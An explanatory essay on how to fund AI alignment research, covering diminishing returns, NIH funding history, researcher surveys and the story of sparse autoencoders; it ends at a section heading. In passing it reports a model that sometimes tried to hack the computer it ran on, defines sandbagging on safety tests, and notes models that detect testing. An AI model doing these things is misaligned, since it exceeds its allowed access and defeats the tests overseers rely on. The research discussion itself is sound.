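Another reader of Ngo's essay suggested a way to tell harmful alignment work from useful work. AI companies already want to fix faults that embarrass them or put off customers, so a donor who funds this work mostly helps them fix and sell their products sooner. Companies have less reason to work on problems that are hard to notice or explain, so an extra researcher on those problems adds more to alignment and less to profits. The reply was that early work on a visible fault can still matter, because a company may start repairing it long before the world would agree to wait for the repair to be finished.

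A funder could apply this by favouring projects that an AI company wouldn't pay for itself. A company would probably pay for a better way to stop a chatbot insulting people, but probably not for a proof that a popular training method can't work. Results on safety tests are a poor substitute for this judgement, because some of the tests mostly track general capability.

Feedback training may also fix a model's visible faults while leaving hidden ones in place, which could falsely reassure companies and lawmakers. Christiano replied that developers would otherwise have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes, and that researchers can still train models without feedback to study them.

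### Ngo's remedies

Ngo no longer thinks that promoting the alignment field broadly is defensible, or that relying on its consensus about which research will help is. On his view, a large sum spread across the field would fund harmful work as well as good work. He would support people of proven integrity who aim at deep scientific understanding, and he is particularly hopeful about agent foundations.

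He also suggests rules for individual researchers. They should choose as if many others will make the same choice, say publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, admit when those beliefs turn out to be false, and sometimes be willing to give up money, prestige or power. He distrusts anyone who concedes that AI development is dangerous but claims their own contribution does slightly more good than harm. He compares them to an investor who believes the market is a bubble and promises to sell just before it bursts.

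Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague tried something like this. In early 2023 the group had ideas for making language models better at carrying out tasks, and decided not to write them up or pursue them. Kulveit said this made it harder to keep staff and get funding, because nobody gets credit for steps they didn't take. The group's funding has since improved. Ngo thinks a smaller community could learn to give that credit. Funders would find this difficult, because anyone can claim to have held back a dangerous idea.

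Theoretical research may have the same problem. Critics of an earlier essay by Ngo pointed out that a deep understanding of intelligence could also help people build more capable AI. He has some intuitions about why such understanding would help alignment more, but acknowledged that he still had to fill this gap in his argument.

### Lobbying instead of research

Research that doesn't speed up anything dangerous can still be a poor use of money if it takes funding from something better. In 2026 some donors and fundraisers argued that research charities had plenty of money while political advocacy had very little, so additional donations should go to advocacy. They said companies can ignore a safety method that slows them down unless a law requires them to use it.

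American tax law contributes to the imbalance. Research organisations are usually charities, which can lobby only to a limited extent and can't campaign, but donors can deduct gifts to them from taxable income. Another kind of nonprofit can lobby without limit, but gifts to it aren't deductible. According to one appeal to donors, the AI industry spent over $100 million on lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest AI safety group that can lobby without limit spent $310,000.

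The same appeal illustrates the tax difference with a donor who has an income of $5 million. A $1 million gift to a research charity costs that donor about $659,000 after federal tax relief, the same as a $659,000 gift to a lobbying group. A dollar given to lobbying therefore has to do about one and a half times as much good as a dollar given to research to be the better choice.

This argument applies mainly to individual donors, who can choose freely whether to fund research or political work from their own income. Private foundations can't fund political campaigns and face strict limits on supporting lobbying, so much of their research money could not have gone to such work.

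The spending figures show that little is spent on lobbying for AI safety, but they don't show how much another dollar would achieve. They also date quickly, since Anthropic has given $20 million to one advocacy group, about 65 times the $310,000. According to the appeal, only three of the 158 grants that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025 were for policy, but a reader soon named several other policy grants of over $1 million each. Those also went to charities, so they did little to fill the gap in lobbying. A former head of a lobbying group estimated that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. His group had struggled to raise money, so he knew the problem first-hand but also had a reason to blame funders.

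Advocacy can also backfire. Ngo is more hopeful about the groups campaigning for a pause than about the rest of the field, but he can easily imagine politicians passing a "Pause AI" bill that in practice lets only the president's favourite laboratory continue.

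## How research output grows with money and people

People who disagree about doubling the field often disagree about how much the next researcher would add. Growth economists have a standard equation for this. They designed it for industries and whole economies, so its usual numbers may be wrong for alignment, but it helps show which guesses matter most.

### The idea production function

The equation is:

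new ideas = δ · A^φ · L^λ

New ideas are the ideas researchers produce in a year, L is the number of researchers, and A is the stock of existing ideas. The three Greek letters are constants. δ (delta) covers whatever else makes research productive, such as good equipment or an easy subject. φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier results help, and negative if people have already found the easy results and only harder ones remain. λ (lambda) describes the effect of adding researchers. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. If it is below one, new ideas less than double, because some of the extra people repeat others' work or are less able.

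With λ = 0.5, output grows with the square root of the staff, so four times the researchers produce twice as many ideas, and doubling the staff gives 41% more. McAleese counted twice as many technical staff in 2025 as in 2022, so the field would have been producing ideas 41% faster in 2025 if A had not changed. At any staff size, the next researcher adds λ times the average output per researcher. If the average is two useful results a year and λ is 0.5, the next researcher adds one result a year.

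Economists don't agree on the value of λ even for fields they have studied closely. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) sets λ to 1 for its main results and checks them with 0.75, at which four times the researchers produce 2.8 times the ideas. It also notes that λ could exceed 1, because researchers help each other. The founders of Resolution seem to hope for something like this in putting game theorists and learning theorists in the same building.

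Bloom and colleagues also expected λ to be lower over a short period than over a long one. A field that doubles in one year has to hire whoever is available and will duplicate more work than one that doubles over ten years. This matters because Coefficient Giving's commitments are growing about sixfold in two years. If the number of technical staff keeps growing at 26% a year, it will be 59% higher after two years, and with λ = 0.5 the staff will produce 26% more ideas. Much of the extra money will go to things this form of the equation leaves out, such as computing power.

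The value of φ affects how much early money is worth. If φ is 0.5 and the stock of ideas quadruples, the same staff will produce twice as many ideas a year as before, so early grants make later researchers more productive. If φ is −0.5, the same staff will produce half as many as before, and with λ = 0.5 the field would need four times the staff to keep its old pace.

The equation captures some of the earlier disagreements only roughly. People who think experienced staff are scarce would object to counting a newcomer the same as a mentor. Yudkowsky in effect puts δ close to zero, in which case the other numbers hardly matter. The equation also leaves out Ngo's worry that alignment research speeds up AI development.

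### Work that has to wait its turn

Adding people shortens only the work that they can share. If a solution needs three years of sequential steps and six years of work that new staff could share, it will take the present staff nine years. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling the staff cuts the six years to three, and the total to six. Sixteen times the staff would cut the total to four and a half years, but no staff size would bring it below three.

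The value of extra people therefore depends heavily on the deadline. If dangerous AI arrives in five years, the field in this example needs nine times its present staff to finish in time. If it arrives in two and a half years, no amount of hiring will be enough. A few people can often do the serial work, but they have to start early. If alignment involves many serial steps, a small grant now could be worth more than a large one in three years.

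Money can shorten some steps that have to happen in order. A team with more computing power may finish training a model in a week instead of a month, and so learn sooner what to try next. It is much harder to use money to shorten the time researchers need to understand a surprising result. Most of Karnofsky's 39 projects could run at the same time, while the years of failed attempts that Yudkowsky thinks people need would mostly have to come one after another. So they may disagree about hiring partly because they picture different kinds of work.

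### Ten directions that will probably fail

The production function treats ideas as interchangeable, but alignment researchers disagree about which directions could work at all. In a simple model, each direction has an independent 5% chance of success. If ten teams each take a different direction, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With five teams, it is about 23%. These percentages are illustrative, and the table shows results under other assumptions.

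| Assumption | 5 teams | 10 teams | 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of twenty directions works, and each team tries a different one | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Each direction has an independent 5% chance | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| As above, but people recognise only half of the successes | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| As above, but people recognise every success with 5 teams, half with 10 and a quarter with 20 | 23% | 22% | 22% |
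| All the teams crowd into five directions | 23% | 31% | 41% |
| Every direction depends on the same assumption, which has a 50% chance of being true | 20% | 33% | 44% |
| A solution needs two directions to work | 2% | 9% | 26% |

In the first row, nobody knows which direction is right, yet every extra team adds the same five percentage points, so not knowing where to look doesn't by itself cause diminishing returns. A funder who could rank the directions would have a better chance overall, but returns would fall faster because the funder would pay for the best directions first. Returns do fall in the second row, where the eleventh team adds only three points, because more than one direction can work and a second success adds nothing after the first.

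Crowding has a larger effect. The fifth row assumes that doubling the teams on one direction raises its chance of success by 41%, as it would with λ = 0.5. Twenty teams in five directions then do about as well as ten teams in ten directions. Shared errors also limit what money can achieve. In the sixth row, each direction has a 10% chance if the common assumption is true and no chance if it is false, so even a thousand teams could not raise the overall chance of success above 50%. Irving worries about this kind of limit for AI companies, which all have evidence only from systems below human level.

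If people recognise half of the successes, ten teams have a 22% chance of a recognised success, about the same as five teams whose successes are all recognised. Recognising every success would raise the ten teams' chance by 18 percentage points, as much as doubling the number of teams. A constant recognition rate below 100% lowers the value of every team. If the rate falls as the field grows, because the same few experts have to judge more work, extra teams can add nothing, as in the fourth row.

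The last row shows that returns can also increase. A safe system might need both scalable oversight and interpretability. In that case, doubling the teams from ten to twenty triples the chance of success. A funder who saw poor results from the first ten teams could easily conclude, wrongly, that more teams wouldn't help, and stop funding them.

### Two models of how much to spend

In 2022 Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer used assumptions like these to work out how fast funders should spend. They modelled a single funder who wants the best chance that very capable AI goes well. Each year the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over AI developers, or save the money and earn a return on it. The formula for research progress is much the same as the idea production function, with dollars in place of people and an exponent of 0.3, so doubling a year's research spending gives 23% more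 progress.

The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve. Extra preparation does little at first, then a lot, then little again once success is nearly certain. A funder with enough money to reach the steep part should spend quickly, while one with less money may do better to save. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35% if the problem is hard and the median date for human-level AI is 2030. They estimated actual spending at 3% at most. When they drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges they thought plausible, the best constant rate was only 4% to 6%.

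The model has about 40 inputs, and many of the important ones are guesses. Cook and Corlouer thought the exponent for research could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, so doubling the budget might give anywhere from 7% to 52% more progress. They assumed that alignment spending doesn't affect when dangerous AI arrives, which Ngo would dispute, and left out research by people the funder doesn't pay. They also valued the wider movement's wealth at about $32 billion, more than half of it the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed within weeks.

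A reviewer who had modelled the same question differently thought the approach was sound for a funder who controls the whole budget, but found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For example, the value of saving money for a last-minute effort seemed to depend on whether the model's unit was dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results left out last-minute spending. Another reader pointed out that the model has an unlimited supply of projects, each slightly worse than the last. In reality, a funder may run out of projects worth funding in a given year. The model sets no limit on what economists call absorptive capacity, the amount of new money or people that a field can put to good use in a given time.

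In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, used the value of the lives at stake to estimate how much to spend on reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide on safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones's main case assumes that the risk is 1% in ten years' time, that spending could remove half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, even if people care nothing about future generations.

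Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the simulations it was zero. The result depends largely on how well the spending works, which Jones assumed because there was nothing to estimate it from. If spending a year's GDP removed 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best amount would fall from 15.8% of GDP to 7.2%, and if it removed 10%, the best amount would be zero. So Yudkowsky could accept the value Jones puts on human lives and still conclude that a bigger alignment budget is worthless.

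Even 1% of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, some 300 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Jones's model leaves out who would spend the money and how quickly they could hire, and "mitigation" could include much more than alignment research. The first dollar is also the most effective in his model, while on Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve the first dollars may achieve very little. Jones gives a strong reason to look for useful ways to spend much more, but he can't show that spending another billion dollars on alignment would be useful.

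### Chips, crops and medicines

Other sciences can provide some of the missing evidence. Bloom and colleagues compared progress in several industries with the number of researchers each industry's research budget could hire. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. According to the 2020 version of their paper, keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

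"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity had declined almost everywhere it was measured. In the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year. It also fell at more than 85% of the companies in the paper's sample.

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in percentages, which makes these figures sound worse for alignment than they are. Doubling the transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in 1971 but billions by 2014. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between those years. Measured in transistors added, each researcher's output rose more than 100,000-fold. Their estimate for chips corresponds to a φ of about 0.8, which means that old ideas made new ones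 easier to find. For the whole economy, φ is about −2.4, which means that old ideas made new ones much harder to find.

Whether alignment resembles Moore's law depends on what a solution looks like. If researchers need only one method that works for all later systems, they don't have to keep improving safety by the same percentage each year. If every generation of models needs new safeguards, the field may have to grow constantly just to keep up.

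The age of a field matters too. For two types of cancer research, productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it began to fall. Bloom and colleagues suggested that ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas. Alignment researchers have had models worth experimenting on for only a few years, so the field could still be in that early stage. However, Bloom and colleagues had something to count in every industry they studied, such as transistors, bushels or deaths. Alignment has no such measure, so its researchers could not easily tell whether their productivity was rising or falling.

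### Large fields and large teams

Growth can also change which ideas people notice. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They compared years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many, and measured whether each paper disrupted earlier work or developed it. Roughly, a paper is disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the older papers it built on.

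When a subject published 1,000 papers a year, 49% were disruptive, compared with 27% at 10,000 papers and 13% at 100,000. The most cited papers also became harder to displace. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of all citations when the subject published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans think overloaded readers rely on work they already know, and that new ideas arriving all at once compete for attention until none spreads.

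Although the shares fell, the number of disruptive papers rose from 490 a year in a subject with 1,000 papers to 13,000 in one with 100,000. A hundred times as many papers therefore contained about 27 times as many disruptive ones, as if λ were 0.7. The number of the most disruptive papers, the top 5% by this measure, rose only about sevenfold, from 88 to 600, as if λ were 0.4. Most of that increase came before the subject reached 10,000 papers.

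Field size may not be the cause of the shortage of disruptive papers. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans considered whether small, new fields explore many ideas until they find a fruitful one, which then attracts more people. That success would explain both the growth and the shortage. Size still had an effect after they allowed for the passage of time, but they couldn't rule out other causes.

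Alignment is probably near the small end of the study's range. If the 600 technical staff McAleese counted each published two papers a year, the total would be 1,200. At 26% annual growth, the field would take ten years to grow tenfold. These results therefore give little reason to fear that another few hundred people would keep new ideas from being noticed. But alignment researchers also read and publish in the wider field of artificial intelligence, which was already among the ten largest subjects in the study. A new idea about alignment may still have to compete for attention there.

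Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans reported in 2019 that small teams tend to disrupt earlier work and large ones to develop it, based on more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams, so it isn't just that small teams attract unusual scientists. For a field that still lacks a convincing approach, adding many small teams seems better than enlarging existing ones. Larger teams may suit work with a clear plan, such as many of Karnofsky's projects. An organisation the size of Resolution could do some of both, since each of its research directors will choose a separate team.

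### When the NIH doubled its budget

The closest precedent for a sudden rise in funding comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2009), its budget grew from $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003 and then almost stopped growing. By 2009 the NIH was on track to spend 13.4% less on biomedical research than five years earlier.

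The extra money had less effect on research than its supporters had hoped. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* found no dramatic increase in high-quality research, and recommended slow, steady growth instead of a surge. The Scientist's *Is the NIH budget saturated?* used a cruder test, counting papers. American laboratories published more biomedical papers after the increase, but publications also rose elsewhere, so the money may not have been the reason. Neither finding is strong evidence of waste, because research can take many years to pay off and nobody knows what would have happened without the increase.

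The harm to young scientists is clearer. Laboratories hired and trained people during the boom, and those people then had to compete for grants from a shrinking budget. The share of applications that won a grant fell from 31% in 1998 to 18% in 2011. The share of grants going to early-career scientists fell from 23% in 1998 to 15% in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen's *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* blamed the combination of rapid growth and sudden slowdown for serious problems in the market for researchers.

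The NIH budget grew by about 14% a year during the doubling, far more slowly than Coefficient Giving's commitments are growing now. Alignment already lost funding suddenly once, when FTX failed. Much of the possible future funding depends on the share prices of two AI companies, so it could disappear just as quickly. Funders could reduce this risk by committing money for several years and keeping some in reserve, but they would then spend less now, a serious drawback if little time remains to solve alignment.

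The early history of the NIH may be a better guide for a small field. In *Taking Stock*, Sampat reports that the NIH's budget grew from $3.4 million in 1946 to $81.1 million in 1955 and $959 million in 1965. Official reviewers kept asking whether the budget had outgrown the supply of worthwhile projects. Reviewers in 1965 concluded that the public was getting its money's worth, but warned that judging applications took too much of scientists' time. Vannevar Bush, whose 1945 report had made the case for public research funding, told Congress in 1963 that too much money would "inevitably support the trivial and mediocre". Most of the official reports were more positive than Bush, though they relied mainly on impressions.

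Sampat reviews several later studies that have better evidence about the value of extra grants. One used quirks in NIH budget rules that gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their quality. An extra $10 million led to 2.3 more private-sector patents, about half of them for diseases outside the funding institute's main area. Another study looked at the grants that the NIH would not have made with a 40% smaller budget. About half of recently approved drugs had a patent that cited research from at least one of those grants. This suggests that lower-ranked projects in a very large field can still be useful, although a citation doesn't prove that a drug depended on the research.

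The results for individual researchers are less consistent. Winning an NIH postdoctoral fellowship raised a young scientist's output over five years from 4.6 papers to about 5.3. For ordinary research grants, which averaged $1.7 million, economists found at most a small effect on applicants near the cut-off. Some rejected applicants may have found money elsewhere, so the grants may have changed who paid for the research more than how much was done. The same could happen in alignment if several new philanthropists want to fund the same well-known groups. The fellowship result gives some support to spending on newcomers, though medical postdocs are much easier to supervise than people in a field without agreed methods.

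The terms of a grant can matter as well as its size. Sampat describes a comparison between NIH grantees and similar scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that gives longer grants and lets people change their plans. The charity's scientists produced more novel and highly cited papers, but also more failures. This supports the case for giving someone like Wentworth's Alice a few years without demanding results. However, the charity also chose exceptional scientists and gave them detailed feedback, so longer funding may not explain all the difference.

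### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

Money can also bring people into a field from elsewhere or move them to a neglected part of it. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how much this costs in medicine. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. He reported that the winners published more than the losers and moved closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

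Myers then looked at which scientists chose to apply. Those whose earlier work was close to the topic were far more likely to do so, and the American Economic Association noted that this closeness mattered more than the size of the award. From these choices, Myers estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in return for changing direction by 30%, a common amount in his data. That is more than any common type of NIH grant provides. The estimate depends on how he measured similarity between papers, and it assumes that scientists weigh money against the trouble of switching. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year for a fairly small change.

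The extra cost of targeted grants may still be worthwhile. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) found that the scientists who pursued them might be productive enough to more than cover it. But according to Sampat, their productivity advantage disappeared once Myers accounted for differences between scientists and fields. The NIH may therefore have attracted better scientists without making anyone more productive.

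The $4 million figure is close to the $5 million that Yudkowsky imagined paying each genius to work on alignment, and about twelve times the $333,000 per person in the grant for Tsimerman's institute. The second comparison is unfair to the institute because mathematicians don't have laboratories to rebuild, its visitors commit for only a semester, and some may come because they worry about AI. But Myers's results suggest that many visitors could return to their old subjects when the money stops. Four or five years of changed work would be a poor return on the money in medicine, though it might be long enough for alignment if very capable AI arrives soon.

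Newcomers should be cheaper to direct, because they have no line of work to abandon. A funder who wants more people in agent foundations, where McAleese counted eight, would probably do better to recruit students and recent graduates than to pay interpretability researchers to switch. But those eight would have to train the recruits, so the field couldn't grow quickly. In a few years the recruits will also have specialised, and moving them will be expensive if agent foundations turns out to be the wrong choice. Myers noticed that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change their focus. Such grants could be especially useful in alignment, where many people will probably find that their chosen direction doesn't work.

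## Whether promising directions can be picked in advance

If funders could tell beforehand which directions would fail, fewer researchers would have to change course later. Surveys give some idea of how much alignment researchers agree on which directions are promising, but they can't show whether the researchers are right.

### Three surveys

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who rated research directions on a five-point scale from very unpromising to very promising. They rated evaluations and interpretability highest, followed by work on particular faults in current kinds of models, such as deception. Plans to have AI solve alignment ranked lower, and theory ranked lowest. The researchers also predicted their colleagues' ratings very accurately.

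So the field had an order of preference, and researchers knew what it was. But the same researchers generally didn't think that current research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI, or that existing work covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio suspects that evaluations and interpretability are popular because progress there is easier to measure and brings more prestige, which is close to Wentworth's complaint. The company prefers neglected approaches, which gives it a reason to believe this. It also recruited respondents through posts on two online forums, and only about 40% of the researchers had been in the field for two years or more, so some of their agreement may reflect what newcomers had recently learned from their mentors.

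The researchers predicted each other's views less accurately on whether alignment work could do harm. Most disagreed that they should avoid alignment work that might advance AI capabilities, but they expected their colleagues to see safety and capabilities as incompatible.

A year later O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked a question much closer to the one a funder faces. Working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety and security, and 53 took part. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The statement for importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The statement for tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would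 bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score for promise was its two average ratings multiplied together. The table shows a selection from the 76 areas that had enough ratings to rank.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 | 9 |
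| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 13 | 7–8 |
| Model organisms | 4.07 | 3.86 | 22 | 14 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 32 | 10 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 | 8 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 53 | 10 |
| Feature and circuit analysis (interpretability) | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 | 6–7 |

Wentworth gave Bob the problem of debate and Alice the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Respondents rated eliciting latent knowledge as slightly more important and slightly harder to advance, though with so few ratings the difference could be chance. These ratings don't suggest that the field sees one problem as serious and the other as a distraction.

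A single rating can change the ranks substantially. Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow came first because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, it would have fallen to sixth. The respondents also rated only areas they knew, and most of the people invited had written key papers in those areas, so the ranks of two areas often come from different groups, each judging its own subject. O'Brien and colleagues were encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but that may only show that researchers believe in their own work.

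The amount of disagreement within each area is more informative. Sixteen people rated the tractability of work on uncovering hidden abilities in models, and their answers had a standard deviation of about 0.4. For the twelve who rated work on building verifiable and robust AI architectures, it was 1.7. An even split between answers of 1 and 5 would have given about 2. In general, O'Brien and colleagues found the most agreement about evaluating, monitoring and detecting danger, and the most disagreement about building mechanisms to prevent it, so a funder has much less consensus to go on when choosing prevention work.

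The most recent survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, suggests that some leaders of the field would put extra resources into areas other than technical safety research. In it, 59 people who attended a private summit in February 2026 chose up to three of 14 fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth, well behind advocacy and policy. Respondents also leaned slightly towards spending less on the risk of misaligned AI taking control. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 wanted to spend more on this risk, while those who expected it later wanted to spend less.

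One commenter thought some respondents had assumed a fixed budget, where more for one cause meant less for another. The commenter also thought others had voted for everything to grow, and estimated that the invited group represented about 30% of the thinking on these risks. One of the organisers agreed that the event selected for certain views but thought the effect was smaller. Even within this group, people debated how well alignment was going and whether having AI do alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope.

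### A list that everyone can sign

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. A committee had drafted a document from existing reports and lists, and it revised the draft several times in response to comments. The result, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), covers ways to assess risks, build trustworthy systems, and monitor and control systems in use.

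The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and MIRI. They took part as individuals, but MIRI had announced more than a year earlier that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Someone with that view can still put their name to the list, because it doesn't rank its topics or estimate anyone's chance of success. Adding a topic is also an easier way to satisfy a critic of a draft than persuading someone else to drop one.

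*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* goes a little further by identifying problems that became more urgent over the past year, such as models that can detect when someone is testing them and powerful models that anyone can download and modify. It also adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because efforts at prevention had shown gaps. It describes "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities" as encouraging. This agreement can help a newcomer choose a subject or a government judge whether a proposal is relevant. But a funder with $100 million still couldn't use the document to divide the money between interpretability and scalable oversight, and the document names no line of work that people should stop.

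Some topics on such a list may even conflict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a model's awareness of its own situation. Greater awareness may help a model avoid careless mistakes, but it may also help it sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on a safety test to hide what it can do. A researcher worried about incompetent AI could therefore see progress in a result that a researcher worried about an AI takeover would see as dangerous. Experiments could show how often one goal interferes with the other, but not which harm matters more. So some disagreement about directions would remain even if everyone could predict the results perfectly.

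### Scores at the NIH

Medicine has better evidence on whether experts can pick good research. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha published a study of more than 130,000 grants that the NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that reviewers had scored one standard deviation worse led on average to 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The pattern persisted after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' past work and institutions, so the reviewers weren't just favoring well-known applicants.

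A year later, however, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the same data, looking only at the 102,740 funded grants that reviewers had placed in the top 20%. Within this group, the scores were a poor guide to which grants would be productive.

Both findings can be true. Suppose that scores and later results have a correlation of 0.5 across all applications, so that the scores account for 25% of the variation in results. The scores in the top fifth are much closer together. If the full set of scores follows a bell curve, the correlation within the top fifth drops to about 0.26, and the scores account for only 7% of the variation there. The same reviewers have a harder task in this group because the applications are all good. An average difference can also be real without helping much with a single decision. With 130,000 grants, a statistician can easily detect a 7%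 difference in publications, even though two grants with identical scores may differ by far more.

Li and Agha's findings are somewhat reassuring for funders of alignment research, because they show that expert judgement has predictive value. But NIH reviewers mostly compare projects within a field whose methods they share. Neither study tested whether experts can choose between whole approaches, such as debate and agent foundations. Both also covered only funded grants, so they don't show what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

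Citations are also an imperfect measure of success because they partly reflect what other researchers in a field think of the work. If most alignment researchers were wrong about what matters, as Wentworth believes, reviewers could give high scores to the wrong projects and colleagues could cite them heavily, so the scores would still appear to predict success.

### The rise and fall of sparse autoencoders

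Interpretability offers a case in which researchers did find a way to test a popular direction. A language model represents the text it is processing as thousands of numbers, called activations. It has far more concepts than numbers, so it spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Its training minimises:

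rebuilding error + c × total activity in the list

The constant c sets how strongly the training favours zeros. Researchers hoped that each entry, known as a feature, would then stand for a single concept, such as cats or dishonesty. But the formula has no term for concepts, and nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare the features with.

An interim report on sparse autoencoders appeared in December 2022, and a much more prominent one, *Towards Monosemanticity*, followed in October 2023, according to the forum topic page *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* that researchers found what looked like a feature for God in a tiny model, and that tens of millions of dollars poured into the field. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote in *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed* that the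 method was very promising but had yet to beat simpler ones "in a fair fight on a real world task".

In March 2025 Nanda's team, including Smith and Rajamanoharan, reported comparing two ways to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained detectors of both kinds on about 4,000 examples, some of which used tricks to get round the chatbot's safeguards, then tested them on different requests with new tricks. The simpler kind was a linear probe, which finds one direction in the activations that separates harmful examples from harmless ones. The other kind used a few meaningful features, and the team expected it to cope better with unfamiliar tricks.

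The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector that used a single feature couldn't learn the training examples. One that used about twenty features could, but it did noticeably worse on the new tricks. Training the autoencoder on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. The team removed these differences, which may have helped the linear probes, since the probes could otherwise have learned to rely on them.

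The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It based this on more than one experiment. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 paper, also found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how the researchers repeatedly believed promising results that disappeared when they tried harder to find a good simple method for comparison. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also worked on the 2025 paper, so it isn't fully independent of DeepMind's result.

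People still use sparse autoencoders in 2026, but they expect less of them. In February, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) was still testing whether they beat random baselines. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool for studying worrying behaviour but said they were unwieldy, because even a short conversation can activate thousands to millions of features. One remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn first. An AI judge preferred the resulting descriptions 77% of the time, though they made it harder to tell one turn from another.

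Alexander describes a case that shows the use and the limits of the tool. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on, and the features active at the time concerned security risks and unsafe code. When researchers suppressed those features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise what it shouldn't do.

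The original investment was defensible. Smith and colleagues argued that it made most sense when it still seemed possible that the method would transform all of interpretability, and a small chance of that could justify a lot of work. The stronger criticism is that researchers should have tested the method earlier. Linear probes were already familiar and required few resources, and Nanda had said publicly what evidence was missing. A funder in 2023 might not have been able to predict the result, but could have made part of the funding conditional on a comparison with the best simple method.

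DeepMind's team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would ever be useful for ambitious tasks, they should make something new possible today. That kind of test would not suit every direction. Agent foundations would fail it almost by definition, since its supporters don't expect it to improve current models. Smith and colleagues also acknowledged that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will eventually fix. A funder who required immediate usefulness from every direction would avoid some expensive disappointments, but would also push more researchers towards results they can show quickly.

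### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

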